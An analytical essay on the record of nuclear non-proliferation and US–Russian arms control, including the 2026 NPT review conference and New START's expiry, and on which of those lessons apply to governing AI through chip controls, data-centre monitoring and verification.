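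Andrew Coe disputes Miller's view that rewards work less well than penalties. France and Pakistan took American benefits and kept their nuclear programmes, but Coe argues that both expected to receive the benefits whatever they did. A reward that doesn't depend on behaviour can't change it, so these cases are weak evidence about conditional rewards. Penalties must also depend on behaviour to change it, as Pakistan's experience after 1979 shows.

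### Why two enemies cooperated

The United States could not have policed the spread of nuclear weapons alone during the Cold War, because the Soviet Union could have armed its allies with them. In a 2015 article, Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why the superpowers cooperated, using a game-theoretic model in which each player's best choice depends on what the others choose.

This example illustrates the basic incentive with numbers that are not from their article. Suppose each superpower values a world in which both restrain their allies at 3, and one in which both let their allies have the bomb at 2. If only one side's allies get the bomb, that side gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each superpower would most like only its own allies to have the bomb. But if the other side is sure to respond in kind, the choice is between 3 and 2, so restraint is better.

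Kennedy feared that Israel's reactor might lead Egypt to ask the Soviet Union for help with nuclear weapons. Each superpower had also seen a nuclear ally become harder to control, the United States with France and the Soviet Union with China.

Coe and Vaynman add that the superpowers had the means to coerce only a few states. The plan worked because most others were willing to forgo the bomb as long as their neighbours did. Some scholars describe the regime as a voluntary bargain and others as a cartel run by the powerful. In this model it has to be both, because the bargain would collapse if a few states could break it freely, and the superpowers could not force most states to comply.

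The historian Leopoldo Nuti accepts that the superpowers cooperated, but he doubts that trouble with France and China was the main reason for the change of policy. He thinks the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike the United States forced the superpowers to stabilise their relationship, and that Moscow was worried mostly about a nuclear West Germany.

A bigger difficulty is that the regime outlived the Cold War. France, China, Argentina and Brazil joined the NPT after it ended, and in 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. One possible explanation is that nuclear powers benefit from restraint even without a formal partnership. *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!*, from the German research institute SWP, notes that it keeps their club exclusive and gives them more influence over allies that have no nuclear weapons. But Macdonald warned that enforcement would become expensive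 for the United States alone, and that a rising China might not want to share the work.

### What the attacks on Iran did to the bargain

In 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and the IAEA verified that it was complying. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018. To keep sanctions useful, Miller (2019) recommended prompt and meaningful relief whenever a state accepts a bargain. A government that expects penalties whether or not it limits its programme has little reason to limit it.

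The United States and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025 and began a second war against Iran on 28 February 2026. At the NPT review conference that spring, the American delegate accused Iran of denying inspectors access and stockpiling uranium enriched beyond any civilian need. According to the United Nations, Iran's delegate replied that two states with nuclear weapons had attacked a country that "obviously had no nuclear activity".

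Governments that feel threatened might conclude from the strikes that they would be safer with a weapon, since Iran was a party to the NPT and the sites struck were under IAEA inspection, whereas North Korea left the treaty, built a bomb and has not suffered a similar attack. They might instead conclude that building a weapon is too dangerous because they could be attacked before it is ready. It is too early to know which effect will be stronger. Strikes on inspected sites may also make governments less willing to tell inspectors where their facilities are.

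The dispute contributed to the failure of the review conference, which ended on 22 May 2026. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the document forward for adoption because he saw no consensus. He called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime".

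The two earlier failures also had more to do with particular disputes than with the ban on acquiring weapons. In 2015, the United States objected to a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022, Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. The treaty's obligations remain in force without a final document, and no new nuclear state has appeared since the first of these failures. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, writes that governments voice strong support for the treaty but follow through weakly.

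A smaller change to the 2026 draft may be more worrying. Viet dropped a paragraph on North Korea's nuclear programme, apparently because Russia objected. Moscow helped build the regime in the 1960s, and Coe and Vaynman's argument depends on this kind of cooperation. A January 2026 brief from the Quincy Institute calls for the superpowers to revive it and warns that Russia and China could otherwise face nearby American allies with their own nuclear arsenals.

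### Allies that are reconsidering

Interest in nuclear weapons is growing among states the regime has restrained for decades. Many NATO members fear Russia and doubt American support will last, so they think it logical to discuss a European nuclear deterrent, according to the European Leadership Network's *How opposing views on nuclear deterrence fracture the non-proliferation regime*. Similar doubts have fuelled debates in South Korea and Japan. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, judges that efforts to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons have been relatively successful, but it examines South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Turkey as potential proliferators.

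Debating whether to build nuclear weapons is far short of starting a programme, and forecasters in the 1960s often confused the two. But if American allies did start to build weapons, the regime would have trouble stopping them with its usual methods, because a threat to withdraw American protection works only on a government that still expects that protection. South Korea gave up its programme in the 1970s partly to keep American support. If it stopped trusting that support, it would have a stronger reason to build a bomb and less to lose by doing so.

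## Did arms control hold back the arsenals of the nuclear states?

Arms control treaties helped shrink the superpowers' nuclear arsenals, but they probably weren't the main cause. Most of the reduction came as the Cold War ended, and governments made much of it without a treaty. The world now has 83% fewer warheads than at the 1986 peak, but the number available for military use has started to rise again, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian weapons expired in February 2026.

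### How many warheads there are

Kristensen and Norris (2013) estimate in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* that states had built more than 125,000 warheads by 2013. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, built about 97% of them. According to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), the number in existence peaked at about 70,300 in 1986 and had fallen to 12,187 by January 2026.

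That last figure is the total inventory, which includes retired warheads that have not yet been dismantled. The military stockpile, meaning the warheads that armed forces could still use, was 9,745. About 4,012 of these were on missiles or at bases with operational forces, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

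The two totals have changed very differently since 2013.

| Warheads | 2013 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, usable | 4,650 | 3,700 |
| Russia, usable | 4,480 | 4,400 |
| China, usable | 250 | 620 |
| Other six states, usable | about 800 | 1,025 |
| All states, retired | about 7,000 | 2,442 |

About nine-tenths of the fall since 2013 was in retired warheads. The United States cut its usable stockpile by 950 warheads, but growth in other countries' stockpiles offset more than half of that. All these figures are estimates, because most nuclear states reveal little about their arsenals.

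The world's usable stockpile rose by about 130 warheads in 2025, though part of the increase came from a reassessment of Russia's forces rather than new weapons. China's arsenal grew from about 600 to 620 warheads. In 2013, Kristensen and Norris thought it might approach the size of France's by the end of the decade, and it is now more than twice as large. Even if China passed 1,000 warheads by 2030, it would have only about a quarter as many usable warheads as either Russia or the United States, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). SIPRI also expects the world's total inventory to start growing in the coming years, because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads more slowly while states deploy new ones faster.

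### What the treaties limited

Four agreements between Washington and Moscow show how the limits changed over time.

| Treaty | What it limited | How the parties checked | What it left free | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites | Warheads per missile, accuracy, bombers | Expired in 1977 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Declarations, inspections, satellites | Missiles on ships and aircraft, all warheads | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
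| START I (1991) | 1,600 missiles and bombers, with 6,000 warheads | Declarations, inspections, satellites, missile-test data | Stored warheads, short-range weapons | Expired in 2009 |
| New START (2010) | 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with 1,550 warheads | Declarations, inspections, satellites | Stored warheads, short-range weapons | Expired in 2026 |

SALT I (Strategic Arms Limitation Talks) limited launchers because satellites could count missile silos and submarines. But the United States and the Soviet Union could still put more warheads on each missile and aim them more accurately. They did this with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to several targets. The total number of warheads worldwide kept rising for 14 years after SALT I.

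MIRVs also made it more tempting to strike first. Suppose two rivals each have 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker aims two warheads at every silo. If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker would use all 100 missiles to hit only 50 silos. If each carries ten, it could hit all 100 silos with 20 missiles and keep 80.

Accuracy matters as well. If two warheads were aimed at each of the 100 silos and each warhead had a 50% chance of destroying its target, 25 silos would survive on average. If better guidance raised that chance to 80%, only four would. The country under attack could still retaliate with missiles on submarines, but a government that feared losing its silos might launch its missiles early in a crisis.

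SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, would have limited the number of missiles carrying multiple independently targetable warheads. The US Senate never approved it, and the United States abandoned its limits in 1986.

The next two treaties led to actual cuts. The INF Treaty, on intermediate-range nuclear forces, led to the destruction of a whole class of missiles. START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, resulted in what the US Defense Department called the "largest arms control reductions in history", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). The 2002 Moscow Treaty lowered the limit to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads on each side, and New START later replaced that limit.

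Kristensen and Norris point out that even these treaties did not require either country to destroy its warheads. A government could take a warhead off a missile and store it. Russia now has about 2,600 usable warheads in reserve, roughly 1,800 of them for short-range weapons, and the United States has about 1,900. Both could therefore deploy many more warheads without building new ones.

New START's counting rules were also lenient, treating each bomber as carrying one warhead however many it could carry. Kristensen and colleagues count the weapons stored at bomber bases, which is why their estimate of Russia's deployed warheads, 1,796, is above the treaty's limit of 1,550.

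### How New START ended

New START stopped working long before it expired. The United States and Russia halted inspections in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed them. In February 2023, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. He argued that American inspections were unacceptable while the United States and its allies sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine, according to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency. Russia said it would still keep to the treaty's limits.

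In September 2025, Russia offered to observe New START's main limits for another year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this "sounds like a good idea to me" but apparently never replied to the offer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The United States wants a "modernized" agreement instead (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*).

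The two largest nuclear arsenals now have no agreed limits for the first time in more than fifty years, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). When the last limits expired, the official declarations that outsiders had used to estimate the size of those arsenals also ended.

### Why rivals rarely agree to inspections

An arms race is expensive, and both sides would be better off if they could keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons. Fear of cheating only partly explains why they seldom agree to do so, because a state could prove its compliance by admitting inspectors. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the inspections themselves can be dangerous. A treaty needs enough transparency to detect cheating, but not so much that it helps one side attack the other.

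In their model, one state might secretly build weapons and the other tries to detect this. Leaving out a discount for future gains and losses, the first state will comply with a treaty that has no inspections if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that the secret programme succeeds before the other state can react, and τ is the chance that spies or satellites detect it if it hasn't yet succeeded. S is the most that complying could be worth to the state, and G is what the new weapons would be worth, both compared with having no treaty. The programme costs k. The left side is the expected loss from ending the treaty, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating.

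Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 20, G is 100 and k is 2. The state will comply if the chance of detection is at least one in three, and satellites might detect large missile silos that reliably. If the weapons were worth 200, the chance would have to be at least 89%. Satellites probably couldn't detect small missiles on trucks that reliably, so the treaty would need inspections.

But inspectors may also learn where a country's defences are weak. Suppose the treaty is worth 50 to the inspecting state and an attack is worth 40. If inspections raised the value of an attack to 60, the inspecting state would do better to break the treaty and attack. The other state, expecting this, would refuse the inspections. If every inspection thorough enough to deter cheating also reveals this much, no treaty is possible.

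Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build and were hard to hide from spies. They failed to limit armies and air forces because that would have required inspections. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few military supplies it had, a shortage one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

During the Cold War, negotiations on a freeze failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded after satellites had improved. Satellites weren't enough to verify the INF Treaty, because the missiles it covered were small and mobile. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that it couldn't accept such inspections by the Soviets. The two sides eventually agreed on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, for example, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of a banned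 type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

Political change might also explain the INF breakthrough. In the mid-1980s, Soviet leaders decided that their generals objected to inspections more to hide incompetence than to protect military strength. They reached this view as relations with the United States were improving, so it is hard to tell how much the new inspection methods mattered by themselves.

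The end of New START fits the theory better. Putin considered the inspections more dangerous once the United States was arming Ukraine, even though they had not become more intrusive. Russia then offered to keep the limits without inspections, which would have given the United States less assurance that Russia was complying.

### Why the arsenals shrank

*New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) credits a series of bilateral agreements with the dramatic cuts in nuclear arsenals since the Cold War. Kristensen and colleagues object that officials often credit recent treaties with reductions that mostly happened in the 1990s. Both views allow for a contribution from START I, which the superpowers signed in July 1991, five months before the Soviet Union broke up.

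The end of the Cold War explains more of the pattern than the treaties do. The superpowers had been signing limits since 1972, but the total number of warheads fell steeply only once their rivalry eased. Some of the cuts were to weapons that no treaty covered. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad and at sea. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar steps in October. Neither government had the right to inspect the other's cuts.

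None of these treaties limited British or French weapons, yet both countries have cut their arsenals by roughly half. Britain's has fallen from about 500 warheads in the 1970s to 225, and France's from about 540 in 1992 to 290. American and Russian arsenals have shrunk by about 85% since 1986, but those countries had far more weapons than they needed, so the treaties don't necessarily explain the larger cuts.

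Old age can't explain the fall by itself, because ageing weapons reduce an arsenal only if the government decides not to replace them all. By 2013, the United States had dismantled almost 59,000 of the more than 66,500 warheads it had built. It dismantled roughly 45,000 of these during the Cold War, when it was also building new ones, and only about 13,000 after 1990.

Cost probably influenced that decision, especially in Russia after the Soviet economy collapsed, but its effect is hard to separate from that of better relations. More recently, high costs seem to have delayed nuclear programmes more often than they have ended them. America's new Sentinel missile is at least four years late and about 81% over its original budget, and Russia's Sarmat is more than eight years late, but both governments are continuing with them.

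The treaties made the reductions easier to check and harder to reverse in secret. Through inspections and declarations, the United States and Russia each learned what the other had deployed, so neither had to plan for the worst case. Without START I, they would probably still have cut their forces, but they would have had less reason to trust that the cuts would last.

SIPRI expects the United States and Russia to deploy more warheads. If they do so in the next few years, New START was probably holding them back to some extent. The increase would be only partial evidence of this, because advocates of a larger American force also want to respond to China.

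### Which kind of limit has a better record?

All the treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear forces have expired or collapsed. The limits on the spread of nuclear weapons to new states have lasted much longer. The NPT has been in force since 1970, and no other state has built nuclear weapons since North Korea.

But the number of warheads has fallen by 83% from its peak, while the number of nuclear states has risen from six to nine since 1970. Whether arms control or non-proliferation looks more successful therefore depends on if one counts warheads, nuclear states or the years their treaties have been in force.

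The answer also depends on the period. From 1970 to 1986, few states built their first nuclear weapons while the superpowers expanded their arsenals to a record size, so the limits on the spread of weapons to new states were clearly working better than the limits on arsenals. From 1986 to 2013, the world's warheads fell by about three-quarters, while North Korea joined the nuclear states. No state has joined them since, but the fall in usable warheads nearly stopped and has recently reversed.

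A lower total doesn't necessarily make a nuclear war survivable for most of the world. The deadliest scenario in the famine study by Xia, Robock and colleagues used 4,400 warheads, and the United States and Russia still have about 8,100 usable ones. Their missiles are also far more capable than those of the 1950s, so comparing today's numbers with the numbers then is misleading.

Limiting the arsenals of nuclear states is also harder than limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. The NPT mostly requires states to forgo weapons they have never had, and powerful countries can punish those that try to acquire them. Nobody could punish the United States or the Soviet Union, so each side's compliance depended on the threat that the other would start building again.

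Inspections are also often less risky for states without nuclear weapons. The IAEA mainly visits civilian nuclear sites, which usually reveal less about a country's defences than a missile base does. Coe and Vaynman give this as one reason the 2015 deal with Iran allowed thorough monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but not of military bases.

The two kinds of site overlapped in Iraq in the 1990s, when inspectors searching for banned weapons wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that handled his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the inspectors even though it had ended its weapons programmes, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence that it was hiding weapons.

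### Does keeping large arsenals encourage other states to build them?

If the nuclear states neglect their promise under Article VI of the NPT to negotiate towards disarmament, other states might feel less bound by their own promises. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, expects the end of New START and the modernisation of arsenals to further undermine the NPT's legitimacy.

Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, examines the arguments for and against a link between the two. A large arsenal can encourage proliferation directly by making a rival feel that it needs its own bomb. Indian leaders, for example, often cite China's weapons as a reason for India's. It can also encourage proliferation indirectly by making states without nuclear weapons less willing to help enforce the NPT. Knopf considers unfairness the strongest reason to expect a link. People often refuse to cooperate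 with someone who has broken a bargain, even when refusing harms their own interests, and governments might react the same way.

Sceptics reply that states build nuclear weapons mainly because of threats from their neighbours. Some even expect disarmament to make proliferation worse, because American allies might want their own weapons if the United States had fewer to protect them with. Knopf responds in the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, a short version of his argument. He says allies tend to judge American promises by the quality of their relationship and defence cooperation with the United States rather than by the number of warheads. He concludes that a serious commitment to disarmament would help non-proliferation, but only modestly.

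Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, analyzed data from 1945 to 2011 and found no relationship between the size of the American arsenal and whether other states explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons. He also found no relationship between the arsenal's size and whether states gave others sensitive nuclear help, or how members of the UN Security Council voted on non-proliferation.

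This is good evidence against the idea that cutting the number of American warheads would by itself persuade other countries not to build their own. It is weaker evidence against Knopf, who argues that states without nuclear weapons care less about numbers than about signs that the nuclear states intend to disarm. One such sign would be American ratification of the treaty banning all nuclear tests. The American stockpile has been below its 1967 peak for as long as the NPT has existed, and complaints about Article VI have continued throughout.

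Kroenig's result also can't rule out an effect as small as the one Knopf expects, because it rests on too few cases, as do the studies of the NPT.

In 1985, when nuclear arsenals were close to their peak, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to reach agreement at the NPT review conference. At the 2026 conference, the five nuclear states in the treaty had a call for disarmament negotiations removed from the draft, according to Chatham House, but the talks failed mainly because of Iran. Large arsenals therefore haven't always prevented cooperation on non-proliferation, and cooperation between the nuclear states may matter more than how many weapons they have.

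### Can new nuclear states restart an arms race?

The spread of nuclear weapons to new states can also weaken the limits on existing arsenals. In 2002, the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited missile defences since 1972. President George W. Bush said the country needed protection from terrorists and "rogue states", a term his government used for North Korea and others. But a defence against a few North Korean missiles might also stop some Chinese ones, which gives China a reason to build more missiles or put more warheads on each.

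In 2013, Kristensen and Norris warned that American missile defences in the Pacific could lead China to deploy MIRVs. China added them to one type of missile in 2014 and to another in 2020. The timing supports the warning, but China has had the technology since the early 1980s and apparently hasn't put MIRVs on the missiles in its three new silo fields. It may be building those silos mainly so that more of its missiles would survive an American attack, which would give it a reason to expand even if North Korea had never built a bomb.

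## How much of the nuclear record carries over to AI?

Most of what kept nuclear weapons from spreading would not stop the spread of an AI model whose weights are public. The conditions that made limits on arsenals possible carry over better to the AI frontier, where a few companies train models in data centres large enough to see from space. However, persuading the owners of those data centres to accept limits is much harder than detecting the buildings.

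### What researchers use the comparison for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The studies cover early attempts to control a new technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions and treaties, and domestic safety rules.

Hatz argues that many studies use the nuclear comparison in ways that don't depend on close similarity, in reply to critics who often say the two technologies are too different for it to help. Some studies borrow concepts. "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" adapts mutual assured destruction, so that a state that tried to dominate others with superintelligent AI would have to expect its rivals to sabotage its data centres. Others draw warnings from history, as when the philosopher Toby Ord argues against putting off AI safety work in the hope that secrecy will keep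 rivals far behind, because Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project despite its tight security. A third group revisits bold proposals from the 1940s to show that governments once took such ideas seriously.

Hatz adds that it is useful to find out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is true, but we can learn from a comparison that is still a bad guide to policy. The review also included only studies that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so it can't show how often the comparison misleads people. Nor can anyone rerun the Cold War to check which of its apparent lessons are based on outcomes that were due to luck.

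### The case against a nuclear model

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a commentary by Horowitz and Kahn in AI Frontiers, bases its argument on three differences between the technologies. AI has uses in almost every part of the economy, whereas nuclear technology matters mainly for weapons and provides less than 10% of the world's energy. AI also has no input that governments can withhold as they can withhold plutonium and enriched uranium. Finally, even a crude, old bomb transforms a state's strategic position, but a slightly better AI model brings only a slightly greater advantage.

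Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can't get without them. They accept that limits on chip exports can delay the spread of AI, but not that the limits can stop it. They would rather build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for a technology that many countries already have.

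The argument about degrees works better for economic and military strength than for catastrophic misuse, since a model doesn't have to be the best available to help someone make a virus. Horowitz and Kahn also allow that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, as many people who fear frontier escalation expect. How well their argument about inputs holds depends on whether a government wants to control the training of new models or the copying of finished ones.

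### Nine conditions

Five conditions helped to keep the number of nuclear states low, and four helped the superpowers to agree on limits to their arsenals.

| Kind of control | Condition | Nuclear weapons | AI | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | A scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips for training, but very little for copying a model | Partly |
| Horizontal | Visible facilities | Reactors and enrichment plants, though some were secret | Large data centres, but not downloaded copies | Partly |
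| Horizontal | Few actors who want the capability | Most states had little use for a bomb | Nearly every state and large company wants AI | No |
| Horizontal | Guarantees in exchange for restraint | An ally's protection, help with nuclear power | Access to chips or models, but nothing to offer a terrorist | Weakly |
| Horizontal | A shared norm | Strong among most states | No agreement against releasing powerful models | No |
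| Vertical | Few parties | Two superpowers | Two leading states and a handful of companies | Mostly |
| Vertical | Countable items | Silos, submarines, bombers | Chips and data centres, but not training methods | Partly |
| Vertical | Verification that protects secrets | Developed over decades | Proposals, but no agreed system | Not yet |
| Vertical | Rough parity | Reached before the main treaties | Closer in models than in compute | Partly |

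### Chips are scarce, but they leak

The supply of AI chips is more concentrated than the nuclear supply chain. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), each good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, using machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML.

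China can't easily replace the AI chips it is not allowed to buy. Huawei's chips are less powerful than those of the American company Nvidia, and it makes fewer of them. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that the combined gap in computing power is about 25-fold. Huawei is also short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

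Smuggling has greatly weakened the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips into China with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. The central estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. Customs records also suggest smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

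Chinese companies can also rent restricted chips in other countries, which is generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute.

Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, shows how hard it is to track AI chips. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request, it couldn't find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Buyers can also hide their ownership. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced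 chips* reports that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California are Chinese-owned.

Chip smuggling is evidence against export controls without inspections, but not against accounting for chips in general, since nobody has set up anything like IAEA inspections for them. The controls have also slowed China down. Even with smuggling, it has far less compute than the United States.

Scarce chips do much less to limit the spread of AI once a developer has released a model's weights. Running a copy takes a small fraction of the chips needed for training, and the person who downloads it may already have them. The closest equivalent to controlling uranium would be guarding the weights while only one company has them.

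### Who would agree to go without?

Most governments gave up little by promising not to build a bomb, but they would give up much more by promising to go without powerful AI, because the same model can write software, help doctors and plan military operations. The critics that Hatz reviews also point out that AI has had no event like Hiroshima to create a consensus about its dangers. The companies that signed the open letter of July 2026 regard releasing model weights as good for security, so the norm in much of the industry favours diffusion.

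A narrower promise might be easier to get. Few governments want the public to have a model that helps people make viruses, even if they want its other abilities. One of the studies in Hatz's review draws a similar lesson from the INF Treaty, which depended on telling banned missiles from permitted ones. For AI, the equivalent would be a reliable way to separate dangerous abilities from useful ones. Filtering a model's training data might do this for biology, but separating them would be harder for hacking, since defenders need many of the same skills as attackers.

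Guarantees also give less leverage over AI than they did over nuclear weapons. The United States could press Taiwan to give up its nuclear programme because Taiwan needed American protection. It could offer chips to governments that accept rules on AI, as Belfield proposes, and this might work on states that can't make their own. But a terrorist who has downloaded a model doesn't need those chips, and nobody would offer a terrorist protection in exchange for restraint.

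### What outsiders can see, and what they can't

A research group with no spies can now find and roughly measure an AI data centre in another country. In November 2026, Cottier and Bye used commercial satellite images to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*). They estimated its power capacity from the visible cooling equipment and excluded buildings with too little cooling for powerful AI chips. One image seemed to show water vapour above a cooling tower, and another had coloured "ghosts" where fans were turning, which suggested that the buildings were in use.

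Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to conclude that the site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents. It is one of the largest data centres in China, but has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

The 90% range for the Huawei site's present capacity is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so if a treaty capped each site at 100,000, satellites alone couldn't show whether Huawei was complying. Inspectors could count the chips exactly and still not know whether the chips were training a stronger model or answering customers' questions, whereas the purpose of a missile silo is clear.

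Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, considers how to close that gap for training runs that use thousands of specialised chips. Each chip could keep a log of its activity that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. Inspectors would check that the chips were where their owners said and look for tampering. If researchers could make the method secure enough, inspectors could then use the logs to check compliance without seeing the data or the model.

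Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the remaining problems would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors managed. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Under New START, inspectors counted a missile's warheads under a soft cover that hid their design. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting large data centres would cost about the same as IAEA inspections or less. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones, so Baker recommends starting with a limited system for AI that governments can expand quickly.

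The nuclear record is encouraging but limited. The strongest inspection system of each type has no known major failure, though few governments are known to have seriously tested one. Weaker systems repeatedly missed secret facilities. Inspectors also had help that might be harder to get for AI. The IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear sites in four states, and in three of them it began mainly because of tips from intelligence agencies. Enriching uranium also leaves particles that inspectors can collect as evidence, whereas chips leave no such trace.

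A deeper problem, according to Fujimoto and Benz (2026) in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, is that no objective test shows whether an AI system will cause harm. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, as with the missile sensors used under the INF Treaty. Baker's method avoids this difficulty by checking the computing instead of the model, so it could enforce a limit on training but not show whether the limit was low enough to be safe.

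Secrets are also easier to steal from a data centre than from a missile base, because an inspector can't carry off a missile, but someone who gets into a computer that stores a model could copy all of it. A rival government's inspectors would therefore worry a company much more than METR's staff worried Anthropic, even if the inspectors asked to see less.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946, was far more ambitious than the NPT. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) describes it as the first formal American proposal for international control of nuclear energy. An international organisation would have controlled the raw materials and had a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place.

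The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues at the research institute RAND concluded in 2025 that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They argue that the NPT became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from other states. In their view, a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what a stable balance would look like.

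This comparison partly explains the difference, but the Baruch Plan would also have stopped the superpowers from running their own nuclear weapons programmes, whereas the NPT let them keep their arsenals and asked other states to go without. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, stress that support for radical control in the 1940s was broad but often "tenuous and cynical". They also blame secrecy, fears about sovereignty and American domestic politics, so parity alone might not have saved the Baruch Plan.

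A freeze on AI compute today would have much the same flaw as the Baruch Plan, because China would probably see it as a way to preserve the American lead. By the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips, not counting smuggled ones, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That was less than any one of the largest American cloud companies owned. China's models are only months behind, so a limit on what models can do might look fairer than a limit on chips, but it would be much harder to verify.

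Parity also gives rivals more reason to cut precautions. If China caught up, an agreement might become easier to reach, but the two sides would probably be at their most reckless until they signed one.

### Does AI reverse the nuclear pattern?

At least until the late 1980s, preventing the spread of nuclear weapons to new states proved easier than limiting existing arsenals. With AI, spread might be harder to prevent than escalation at the frontier is to limit, because copied models are harder to contain than bombs, while a few huge data centres may be easier to monitor than missiles.

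*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests that nuclear-style governance could suit AI that poses serious risks, requires substantial resources and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. The governance of genetic engineering might be the better model for AI that is dangerous but widely accessible. Frontier training fits the first description, and a downloadable model with dangerous abilities fits the second.

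The reversal is stronger on containment. A state with a complete bomb design still needs fissile material, which is hard to make and leaves traces, whereas someone with a model's weights already has the finished product. Governments can slow the spread of AI by restricting releases and protecting weights from theft, but they have no equivalent of IAEA inspections, which still work after knowledge of how to build a bomb has spread.

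The claim about watching is only partly right. A data centre that uses as much electricity as a power station produces can't be hidden in a forest or moved at night, as a missile on a truck can. But the number of chips to keep track of is rising fast. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Counting chips could also repeat the mistake of SALT I, which limited launchers but not warheads, because an AI developer with a fixed number of chips could still get stronger models out of them by improving its training methods.

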